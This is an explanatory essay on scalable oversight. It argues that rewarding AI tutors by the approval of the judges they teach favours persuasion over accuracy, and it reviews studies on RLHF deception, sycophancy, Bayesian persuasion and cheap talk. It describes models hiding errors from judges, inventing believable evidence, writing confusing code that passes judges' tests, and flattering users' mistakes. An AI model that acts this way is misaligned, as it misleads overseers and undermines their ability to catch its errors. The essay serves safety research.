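# Rewarding AI tutors by the approval of the judges they teach

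## What is an AI tutor for judges, and why might oversight need one?

An AI tutor for judges is an AI system that teaches people about a field in which it has more knowledge than they do, so that they can assess its answers in that field. A judge can be a person or a weaker AI model, which researchers often use as a stand-in for a person. The idea belongs to scalable oversight, the branch of AI safety research on how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors.

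Teaching is an obvious remedy for a judge who knows too little, but it is hard to decide what to reward the tutor for. The easiest signal to collect is the judge's own approval, but the tutor's lessons may have shaped that approval.

### The oversight problem

Developers shape AI systems largely by rewarding good outputs, which requires someone who can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a central difficulty as getting a reliable reward signal when human supervision is scarce or limited, or when the supervisors are less capable than the system. Suppose a model proposes a new drug molecule and the judge has a general science degree. The judge can see whether the proposal is well organised and whether its steps contradict each other. An experienced medicinal chemist might be worried by one ring in the structure, having seen similar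 compounds damage the liver. The judge lacks that experience and gives the proposal a high reward if it reads well.

The leading developers are counting on some solution to this. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving guessed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to combine character training, some version of scalable oversight and a lot of monitoring. Irving thinks this could work but knows of no strong argument that it will, because the reassuring evidence so far comes from training models that are still below human level in many ways. The alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, wrote in its 2025 research agenda that "no known technical mitigations are reliable past AGI." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

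### How developers turn judgements into rewards

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something and receives a number as a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make highly rewarded behavior more likely. In the board game Go, the rules determine the reward, since anyone can use them to work out who won at the end of a game.

No such rule scores a summary, a piece of medical advice or a research plan, so developers ask people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people typically see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. People are slow and expensive next to computers, which is why developers do not ask them about every answer. They fit a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. A common recipe gives each answer a score r and sets

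P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean the judge is equally likely to pick either answer, and a one-point lead for A means the judge should pick A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The original system then trains on rewards from the reward model, which can score millions of answers without anyone reading them.

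A judge only needs to recognise a good answer, not write one. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Beth Barnes roughly limits what developers can train a system on to questions where people reliably recognise good answers and questions that nobody can answer yet but an experiment could settle. For other questions, the reward model still returns a number predicting what judges would say. Irving and Amanda Askell warned in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that a system that learns from such data may end up with no standard of truth beyond the answers people rate highest.

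Irving told 80,000 Hours that a Go program trained against one opponent of fixed strength will soon pick up habits that beat that opponent but lose badly to a stronger one. A judge of fixed ability is much like the weaker opponent.

### Judges who lack time and judges who lack knowledge

Judges fall short for different reasons, which call for different remedies. A programmer with an afternoon to review a 4,000-line change to software she knows well may miss a flaw that she would find in two weeks. The drug judge would gain little from two weeks with the molecule, unless that time went into learning chemistry. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* lists the two shortages separately, as limited cognitive capacity (designing the best transit system takes more computation than a person can manage) and lack of domain knowledge (deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice may require detailed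 knowledge of medicine and law).

When the judge is short of time or computing power, an argument about the single answer at hand is promising. A reviewer can check line 2,310 once somebody points to it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* describes a similar result from complexity theory, the mathematics of how hard problems are to compute, in which a verifier with little computing power can correctly judge the output of a far more powerful prover. Debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, aims to achieve something similar in training. But the judge still has to recognize a good step when somebody points to it. If two chemists argue about the ring, a judge who doesn't know the chemistry hears two confident claims about the liver and can't tell which is right.

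Experiments only partly support this. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) distinguishes judges who are weaker than the debaters from judges who only lack some information, such as the text a question is about. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) covers both situations, with language models in every role. Judges did better with debate than unaided on reading questions where they lacked information. Results were mixed on the other tasks, which included mathematics, coding and logic.

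Argument helped the judge who lacked information more dependably than the judge who lacked computing power, which at face value is backwards. But the first judge was missing only a passage of text. A debater could quote the decisive sentence, and a judge who reads English could use it immediately. The medicinal chemist's knowledge is closer to an intuitive reaction formed over thousands of cases, which nobody can quote. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which reports favourable results for debate, acknowledges that debate might behave differently on questions that draw on much larger bodies of scientific knowledge. Results elsewhere are also mixed, so the most anyone should claim is that argument may help a judge who is short of computing power.

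In practice, a judge will probably have both shortages. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) expects the long-run gap between people and superhuman systems to cover reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge. Barnes concludes that an overseer has to learn, or at least gain access to, everything the model knows, because otherwise the model could suggest plans that look good but turn out badly. Barnes also gives a simplified explanation of imitative generalisation (also known as learning the prior), a scheme from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that would put the model's knowledge into a form that people find plausible and can consult.

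A tutor is the more ordinary route, since it teaches the judge the relevant knowledge. *Preparing for superintelligent AI tutors* calls this AI pedagogy: using a model as a tutor on tasks where it outperforms people. A good lesson about toxic rings also helps the judge with every later molecule that has one, while an argument about one molecule is mostly of no further use once the judge has ruled on that molecule. Where human experts exist, developers can hire them as teachers or judges, so the case for an AI tutor is strongest where the model outperforms all of them.

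### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

Chess is one such field. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games, and plays at a superhuman level. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched the program's internals for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

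The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations, the numbers that the network computes when it processes a position. To find one, they took a line of play that AlphaZero's search had chosen and a line that the search had rated as worse. They then looked for the sparsest direction v, the one with the least weight spread over the fewest numbers, along which the chosen line scores at least as high as the inferior line at every step:

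minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations at step t of the chosen and the inferior line. (For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality runs the other way.)

The search produces many directions, most of them useless for teaching. To find the teachable ones, Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the full-strength version on fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, and discarded 97.6% of the candidates as a result. They then checked whether each remaining concept fitted the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than those in human games, and removed the 27.1% that did not.

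The lessons for the grandmasters contained no explanations. Each player first solved puzzles unaided, four for each of three or four concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts, which were not labelled by concept. In one puzzle a grandmaster playing White put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero put it on g5, where Black chases it back to e3 by pushing a pawn to h6. The detour helps White because the pawn move weakens the cover around Black's king. A few moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

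| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved. Of the 13 concepts, they did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two. These are small numbers, and there was no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without AlphaZero's lines. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may just have learned to expect strange-looking moves, though they think players at this level look for such moves anyway. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Scores changed by whole puzzles, rising on eight concepts and falling on two, for a net gain of eleven, and any 13 numbers that fit this description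 have a standard error of at least about 0.3. The gain probably survives the correction, but the evidence for it is weaker. The researchers' own description, "proof of concept", seems right.

It is still a good proof of concept for AI tutoring. The best players in the world lacked some usable knowledge that a machine had, and they seem to have learned a little of it after a handful of examples. They also called the ideas "clever" and "very nice", but nobody used those compliments to measure learning.

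Two features of the study limit how well it applies to tutors for judges. The grandmasters were students who did not go on to grade AlphaZero, and nobody rewarded AlphaZero for pleasing them. The test also counted a solution as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's own move, so it measured agreement with the teacher. That is tolerable in chess, because wins and losses have established how strong AlphaZero is. In a field with no such independent measure of the teacher's skill, the same test would mark a student correct for repeating the teacher's mistake.

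### Three things called approval

A tutor for judges would need its own reward, and "approval" could mean several things. Suppose the drug tutor gives an hour's lesson on liver toxicity. The judge might rate the lesson nine out of ten. The judge might accept the tutor's answers, for instance by signing off its verdict that compound 14 is safe. Or the judge might move toward the tutor's view that a certain ring is harmless, giving it a 30% chance before the lesson and 80% afterwards.

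These measurements can easily give different results. A judge can give a clear and funny lecture top marks but remain unconvinced, or loathe a lesson and still be persuaded by it. A tired judge can sign off on compound 14 without having changed their mind about anything. So an experiment on ratings does not settle what would happen if developers trained a tutor on acceptance, and it matters which of these measurements the researchers collected in each study.

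An approval reward is any training reward that rises with the judge's rating, acceptance or movement toward the tutor's view. Every such reward measures the judge's response. If the ring were in fact toxic and the lesson were the same, word for word, the rating, the signature and the 80% would not change unless the judge already knew enough to object. Approval gives information about the truth only through what the judge can check, and judges need a tutor because they can't check very much.

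### A grader whom the tutor changes

In ordinary RLHF, the system changes while the judge stays roughly the same, but a tutor changes the judge as well. The nearest everyday case might be a finance department that trains its company's auditor and earns a bonus when the auditor signs off on the books. Good training could help the auditor catch more problems, so that the department finds honest books the easiest to get signed. But if the auditor learns from the department that a dubious practice is normal, the auditor will approve it for years in good faith.

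In the second version, the lesson and the answers can share the same error. A judge wrongly taught that the ring is harmless will approve every molecule that contains it, so the check fails exactly where the tutor is mistaken. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of errors will together miss 1%, but if the first checker taught the second, they could together miss close to 10%. A reward model fit to the taught judge's choices would then make the same mistakes on answers that no person reads. UK AISI already considers it an open problem that human judges may be systematically wrong on certain questions. A tutor rewarded for approval could create such errors as well as exploit existing ones.

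A new judge does not solve this problem, because someone who has had no lessons is free of the tutor's influence but cannot see what is wrong with the ring.

The claim to test is that training a tutor on the approval of the judge it teaches rewards the tutor for being believed, whether or not the judge has learned anything true. The main alternative is a held-out reward. The judge answers new questions that appeared in no lesson, without the tutor's help, and the tutor's reward is the judge's improvement over their earlier score. The answers must be independently checkable, meaning that somebody can establish them without relying on the tutor or the judge it taught. The drug judge, for example, could be tested on compounds whose toxicity a laboratory has already measured. A 2025 proposal, *Teaching Teachers How to Teach*, outlines a similar method for language models. A teacher model writes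 several explanations, a student model answers questions with each one available, and training favours the explanations that raise the student's scores. The proposal reports no results and leaves the marking to "a grader", so whether the answers are independently checked depends on where that grader gets them.

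## Why does a reward for approval favour persuasion over accuracy?

The incentive already appears in a model with three numbers. Suppose the drug tutor gives a lesson on liver toxicity and then proposes verdicts on a long list of compounds, and the judge accepts or rejects each one. Let p be the share of the tutor's verdicts that are right. After the lesson, the judge accepts right verdicts at rate t and wrong verdicts at rate f, the false acceptance rate. If every acceptance earns the tutor one point, its average reward is

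approval = pt + (1 − p)f

The judge handles a case correctly by accepting a right verdict or rejecting a wrong one, so

judge accuracy = pt + (1 − p)(1 − f)

Approval and accuracy have the same first term, so a lesson that raises t by helping the judge recognise good verdicts raises both equally. But each unit added to f raises approval by (1 − p) and lowers accuracy by the same amount.

### Two lessons on liver toxicity

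Suppose the tutor is right 70% of the time. Lesson A explains which ring structures tend to damage the liver and how to spot them. Lesson B fluently describes successful drugs and leaves the judge feeling that most worries about toxicity are exaggerated.

| | Lesson A | Lesson B |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted (t) | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Wrong verdicts accepted (f) | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Approval | 0.66 | 0.905 |
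| Judge accuracy | 0.90 | 0.725 |
| Share of accepted verdicts that are right | 95% | 73% |
| t − f | 0.80 | 0.15 |

A judge who skipped the lesson and accepted everything would be correct 70% of the time, because the tutor is. After lesson B, the judge is correct 72.5% of the time, yet lesson B earns the tutor 37% more reward than lesson A.

Rewarding approval does encourage some real teaching. A judge who tossed a coin would score 0.50 on both approval and accuracy, and lesson A improves on both. Developers who only compared lesson A with no lesson would see both rise, and could reasonably conclude that approval works as a reward. The problem appears when training produces something like lesson B, which it probably will because it tries so many variants.

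The lesson also changes how much the tutor gains by being right. Replacing a wrong verdict with a right one raises the chance of acceptance from f to t, a gain of t − f. After lesson A, that gain is 0.80, and a tutor that went from 70% right to always right would raise its approval from 0.66 to 0.90. Lesson B raises approval to 0.905 without correcting any verdicts, and perfect verdicts would then add only 0.045. A lesson that leaves the judge barely able to tell right verdicts from wrong ones therefore also removes most of the tutor's incentive to be right.

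The difference t − f is also central to research on unreliable graders. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same question, when the grader sometimes passes wrong answers and fails right ones. Training moves toward right answers as long as t − f is positive, but more slowly when it is small. When t − f is zero, training drifts, and when it is negative, training moves toward wrong answers. On this analysis, a tutor that gives lesson B would still improve its verdicts, but much more slowly.

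Suppose the tutor moves on to a harder class of compounds, where only 40% of its verdicts are right. After lesson A, approval falls from 0.66 to 0.42 while the judge's accuracy stays at 0.90. After lesson B, approval falls only from 0.905 to 0.86, while the judge's accuracy falls to 0.50. Developers who watch approval would notice the tutor's decline after lesson A but could easily miss it after lesson B, when the judge has stopped catching mistakes.

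### Why the tutor needs no bad intent

If dropping a paragraph on exceptions raises acceptance from 66% to 68%, training favours dropping it, even if no person or machine intends to mislead anyone.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for RLHF when people see only part of what a system did. It defines deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, whether or not the system intends to deceive. In one of its examples, an agent installs software and can suppress error messages in the log that the judge reads. A judge who is not suspicious enough of a silent log will rate a hidden failure above a visible one, and training then favours hiding failures.

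Their theorem compares the behaviour that looks best to the judge with the behaviour that is best. When these differ, the behaviour that RLHF favours must have at least one of two faults. The first is deceptive inflation, in which the system looks better because the judge overestimates it by more than before. The second is overjustification, in which the system gives up real performance to make its good work visible. A tutor would be overjustifying if it spent the whole hour proving that its last ten verdicts were right and taught no chemistry.

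The proof assumes that comparisons are unlimited, that the system's actions determine exactly what the judge sees, and that the way the judge interprets evidence stays fixed. Lang and colleagues leave aside systems that tell people how things turned out. A tutor can change how the judge reads the log, so its case is, if anything, more dangerous than the one in the theorem.

### Persuading with true evidence

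An approval reward can encourage lying. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a model rewarded only for shifting a stubborn listener's belief went from about one fabricated claim per game to more than six. Filtering out false statements would not remove the problem, because a persuader can also sway a listener with honest evidence alone, as *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows.

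In their example, a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants just verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to call, and must report the full outcome honestly. With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, since each defendant is probably innocent. With a perfect investigation, the judge convicts only the guilty 30%.

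The prosecutor's best investigation lies between these. It points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 70 innocent, it clears 40 of the innocent and points to guilt for the other 60. Half of those 60 are guilty, so the judge puts each one's chance of guilt at 50%, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that a judge convicts at 50%. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

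In the acceptance model, p = 0.3, t = 1 and f = 3/7, so approval is 0.60. The judge's accuracy is 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70, the same as if the judge had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence, so only the prosecutor benefits from the investigation.

The prosecutor's strategy depends on the judge having only two choices, to convict or acquit. The rules of probability require a rational judge's average belief in guilt to stay at 30%, which it does with 40 defendants at 0% and 60 at 50%. But the prosecutor gains nothing extra from a belief of 90%, and loses nothing when a belief falls from 30% to zero, because the judge would have acquitted that defendant anyway. The prosecutor therefore does best by raising as many beliefs as possible just enough for the judge to convict.

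The kind of approval being rewarded matters. If the prosecutor were rewarded for the judge's stated probability of guilt instead of for convictions, no honest investigation, however designed, would raise the average reward above 0.30. Lang and colleagues similarly find that a judge who reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the system behaves rates it correctly on average, even without seeing everything, though they call that case unrealistic. A tutor rewarded for moving the judge's stated beliefs gains only when the judge falls short of this standard, as every human judge does.

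In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the prosecutor must commit to a way of producing evidence before seeing the facts. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) argues that text from RLHF-trained models fits this description, because training selects a general policy for producing signals. That seems partly right, since training settles the tutor's habits before the judge sees any particular lesson. But the tutor's judge has no description of those habits, whereas the courtroom judge knows precisely how the investigation works. A judge who overestimates the quality of the tutor's evidence can end up below 0.70.

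Asking the judge more questions helps only a little. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) models a judge who answers many yes-or-no questions after reading a message from an AI system that scores a point for every "yes". If the answers are statistically unrelated, the system's best message leaves the judge exactly as accurate as before. If they are related, the message can help, but it removes at most half of the errors the judge would have made alone. Someone who would get 60 of 100 questions right unaided could reach 80 at most. In the best example the paper constructs, which has six questions, the message improves the judge's score by about 26%. The model also assumes that the judge reasons perfectly and knows how the system chooses its messages.

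Even a long course of lessons may not reveal the truth to the judge. *Keeping in the Dark with Hard Evidence* (Bird and Frug, 2025) studies an agent who sees two genuine test results each round and must show a decision-maker exactly one. Suppose each result points toward the truth with probability θ. When the truth is favourable, both results are favourable in θ² of rounds, and the agent must then show a favourable one. When the truth is unfavourable, at least one result is favourable in 1 − θ² of rounds, so the agent can show a favourable result at most that often.

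At θ = 0.8 those figures are 64% and 36%, so the frequencies cannot overlap and the decision-maker eventually learns the truth whatever the agent does. At θ = 0.6 they are 36% and 64%, so the agent can show favourable results equally often in both cases and the decision-maker learns nothing. The switch comes at about θ = 0.71. In one of Bird and Frug's examples at θ = 0.6, a bureaucrat who dislikes reform initially knows no more than the politician. He discloses results at random for seven rounds and then knows enough to block all further learning, so a politician who needs 95% confidence never reforms. A judge who receives thousands of real case studies from a tutor is therefore safe from this kind of filtering only if the individual cases are informative enough.

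### How preference training amplifies agreement

Sycophancy is closely related to the tutor's problem and has its own formal analysis. A sycophantic model affirms what the judge already believes, even when the judge is wrong, while a persuasive tutor changes the judge's belief to match its answer. Both can earn approval because the judge ends up agreeing with the answer.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference training makes this worse. They start with a base model and a prompt in which the user has signalled a false belief. Training seeks high reward but pays a penalty for straying from the base model. Its ideal solution multiplies the probability of every response y by a weight that grows with the reward:

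π_new(y) = π_base(y) · e^(βr(y)) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward, β measures how hard training pushes, and Z is the average weight, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Let A be 1 if a response endorses the false belief and 0 if it does not. Then

change in the rate of sycophancy = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

with the covariance taken over the base model's responses. In words, sycophancy rises exactly when agreeing responses carry more weight on average than the rest.

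Suppose the base model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and agreeing responses carry twice the weight of corrections in training. After training, the model agrees with the mistake 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8), or 33%, of the time. A base model that agreed only 1% of the time would end up at about 2%. This training amplifies a tendency the base model already has, so the rate stays low if the base model almost never gives in to users.

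When training optimizes only weakly for the reward, sycophancy rises if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than corrections. Stronger optimization gives more weight to extreme rewards, so a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can increase sycophancy even if corrections have a higher average reward.

The reward gap comes from the raters' preferences. For each comparison between an agreeing response and a correcting one, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that raters pick the agreeing response, then average these values across all comparisons. When the reward model can represent the raters' preferences exactly, agreement gets the higher average reward if and only if this average is positive. When it can't, the average has to exceed a margin that depends on how badly the reward model fits.

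Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons and still produce a learned reward that favours correcting the user. Suppose raters compare one agreeing response with ten corrections. They pick the agreeing response 55% of the time against nine of the corrections, but only 5% of the time against the tenth, which is especially strong. The log-odds of picking agreement are +0.20 for each of the nine and −2.94 for the tenth. The average is slightly negative, so the learned reward favours correcting the user.

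The researchers then measured the gap in public reward models. They gave each model 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses per prompt, on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers generated several responses and kept the one with the highest reward, generating more responses increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest. Correction therefore had the higher average reward on most prompts, and the result does not show that preference training always increases sycophancy. The theory behind it also assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, neither of which developers have.

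Shapira and colleagues suspect that sycophancy grows more when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, because that person shares any misconception the prompt contains. A judge who has learned a misconception from the tutor would likewise hold it while rating the tutor's responses.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction to the reward that stops sycophancy from rising, which is a penalty on responses that endorse a false belief. Applying the penalty requires someone who can tell which beliefs are false, and in the drug tutor's field the tutor may be the only one able to do so.

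### When approval and accuracy agree

The conflict weakens when the tutor is almost always right. After lesson A the judge's accuracy is 0.90 whatever p is, while after lesson B it is 0.20 + 0.75p, which is higher once p passes about 0.93. Above that point, the judge does better by trusting the tutor than by second-guessing it, so the same lesson earns the most approval and produces the most accurate judge.

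Suppose a tutor gives 1,000 verdicts and is right 95% of the time. After lesson A, the judge wrongly rejects 95 good verdicts and accepts 5 bad ones. After lesson B, the judge rejects about 48 good verdicts and accepts 40 bad ones. Lesson B gives higher accuracy, 91.25% compared with 90%, only because accuracy treats wasting a safe compound and approving a toxic one as equal mistakes. Developers who already knew the tutor was right this often would also need a judge much less.

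A small incentive can also have a large effect. Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that when several behaviours earn nearly the same reward, a tiny change in the reward can make the best policy jump from one to another. Xu uses this to explain how RLHF might shift a model from truthful answers to persuasive but misleading ones. Adding a bonus for randomness to the reward smooths out the jumps but lowers performance somewhat. If two lessons teach equally well, a little extra approval for the more flattering one could determine which one the tutor learns to give.

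The conflict disappears if the tutor cannot raise f. Approval can then rise only through t or p, and an increase in either is desirable. A higher p also improves the judge's accuracy, as long as the judge accepts right verdicts more often than they reject wrong ones. For example, if the judge can run a computer program and see whether it crashes, a smooth lesson will not convince them that a program that crashed ran successfully.

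The judge's checks do not have to be perfect for this. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), researchers trained models on tasks with unit tests, which are small automatic checks on code, and randomly corrupted the grader's decisions. The best average test score was 0.892 when 5% of wrong answers passed and 5% of right answers failed, and 0.869 when both rates were 30%. It fell as far as 0.781 only when the grader was no better than a coin toss. Most of these figures come from single runs, so the small differences mean little, but scores stayed high despite a lot of random error.

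*Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that a system can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones, which is why random errors are harmless. Because f is an average over many kinds of wrong verdict, the tutor could raise it without changing the judge. Suppose the judge catches every bad compound except those with one particular ring. The tutor could then raise f by making more of its mistakes on compounds with that ring. So the condition is stricter than it looks. The lesson must leave the judge's errors unchanged, and those errors must also have no pattern that the tutor can find.

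Approval and accuracy also align again if the judge later learns the truth and adjusts the reward. Suppose the judge discovers a wrongly accepted verdict with probability q, takes back the point and subtracts a further penalty c. A wrong acceptance is then worth (1 − q) − qc on average, which is negative whenever q is greater than 1/(1 + c). If the tutor loses only the original point, the judge must catch every mistake to remove the incentive entirely. With a further penalty of nine points, the judge needs to catch only slightly more than one in ten.

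Liver damage can take years to show up in patients, and a training run won't be held up that long, so this is less encouraging than it sounds. The lesson might also lower q, since a judge who believes a ring is harmless has no reason to order the test.

Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) models workers whose pay depends on a supervisor's subjective evaluation. The supervisor has a rough estimate of some quantity, and a worker can put in effort to get a better one. The blog Overcoming Bias explains in *Why Yes Men* that if nobody will ever learn the true value, the supervisor can only reward the worker for landing close to the supervisor's own estimate. The worker then does well by guessing what the supervisor thinks, and some of what the worker learned is lost. Prendergast shows that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay altogether so that the worker reports honestly. Unlike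 Prendergast's workers, an AI tutor can also give the judge the estimate that the judge will use to evaluate it.

### A judge who knows the tutor's incentive

A natural objection is that if developers tell the judge that the tutor earns a point for every acceptance, the judge will discount what the tutor teaches, and the tutor will gain nothing by persuasion.

Game theorists model this as cheap talk. An informed sender can send any message without penalty, and a receiver who knows the sender's incentive decides what to do. Unlike the prosecutor, the sender cannot commit in advance to a way of producing evidence. In the worst case, the sender always wants the receiver to accept. As Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 4*, notes for an MIT economics course, no message can then help the receiver decide whether to accept. If some message made acceptance more likely, the sender would use it for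 good and bad verdicts alike, and it would stop carrying information.

In the acceptance model, this judge ends up with t = f. The judge can rely only on p, and so accepts everything when p is 0.7 and rejects everything when p is 0.3, with an accuracy of 0.70 in both cases. Lesson B can no longer deceive this judge. But because the judge can't tell the two lessons apart, the 0.20 of accuracy that lesson A would have added is also lost. That is a serious loss for a scheme meant to teach the judge.

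Most real incentives are less extreme. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Sobel and Crawford (1982) analyse senders whose interests partly match the receiver's. They find that the sender effectively reports only a range in which the truth lies. Under further assumptions, they find that the receiver does better as the sender's interests get closer to the receiver's.

In a numerical version of a standard example from Wolitzky's notes, the highest safe dose of a drug is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The judge wants to set the dose at that value, but the tutor's reward is highest when the judge sets it 0.1 too high. If the judge took precise reports at face value, the tutor would add 0.1 to each of them, so the judge can't trust precise reports. The most informative report the judge can trust is whether the safe dose is below or above 0.3. The judge then chooses the middle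 of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. The dividing point is 0.3 because, at that true value, the tutor prefers a dose of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65.

The judge's average squared error is 0.031 with this report, compared with 0.083 with no report and zero with a fully honest one. A bias of 0.02 would allow five ranges instead of two, while with a bias of 0.25 or more the tutor could convey no information. In this example the lost precision hurts both the tutor and the judge, and both would be better off if the tutor could prove it was telling the truth.

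Cheap talk can be credible in one case that might be useful to developers. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who wants to sell one, but doesn't care which, to a buyer who will purchase at most one. The buyer learns nothing from claims that both goods are wonderful, but the seller can credibly say which is better. In the example, this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds and also benefits the buyer. By analogy, a tutor that earns the same point for either of two compounds has no reason to misreport which is safer. Wolitzky questions how robust such results are, because even a slight preference on the sender's part could determine the message. If one compound were easier to argue for, the tutor might call it safer even if it wasn't.

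All of this concerns a judge who knows the incentive and reasons perfectly about it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to an AI assistant. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with the assistant for up to five minutes each. The researchers had the assistant argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and used the fifth to measure trust.

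When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. When they did not see it, the consistently wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38% of the time, though the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive. Participants' trust started high and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. True claims were more persuasive than false ones only among participants who were already very confident in their own answers.

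The experiment tested whether people learn from experience to discount a bad adviser. Warning them outright about the adviser's incentive might work better. But a warning that worked perfectly would produce the judge from the cheap-talk model, who isn't misled by lesson B but can't learn from lesson A either. The people who saw the correct answers did better than that, since they kept following the good adviser while they learned to ignore the bad one. They could do this because the answers came from the researchers, not the assistant. A held-out reward would also draw on an independent source.

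## Does training on approval make AI systems more convincing without making them more accurate?

Under the acceptance model, training a system on approval should raise approval and the false acceptance rate while barely changing accuracy. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this pattern with human judges. They trained two language models, both small for the time. One answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote Python programs for competition-style problems.

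Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two separate runs. One used a reward model fitted to people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other used a reward model fitted to general preferences between chatbot answers. They had too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model for that task. But they had seen that most people checking programs relied on two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

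Real people then judged the results. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each passage and argument. Ten computer science and engineering students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
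| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly improved in any of the three runs. After the run in the top row, readers choosing between two answers did worse than chance.

The trained reading model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that people struggled to follow, so they relied on their own tests. In one case, its program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but every test the judge wrote. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its code was tidy enough for people to spot the mistake.

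Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct answers. Accuracy rose, and false acceptance increased much less than under the approval rewards. But on the reading task, the models' arguments were unconvincing, and people often marked themselves as unsure. The reward depended only on the answer, so training did not encourage good explanations. A tutor rewarded only for correct verdicts could likewise improve at chemistry without teaching it any better.

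### The missing stories

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that mistakes in the setup could explain much of this. They found that the training code cut each story to about 480 tokens. GPT-4o compared the cut stories with the originals and judged that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the stories, so they could not reliably reward correct answers. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

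They then fixed the run that used general preferences. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, let the model reason before answering, and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training, whereas in the original run it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. When they kept the other changes but cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains why the model did not improve, but something else contributed to the decline.

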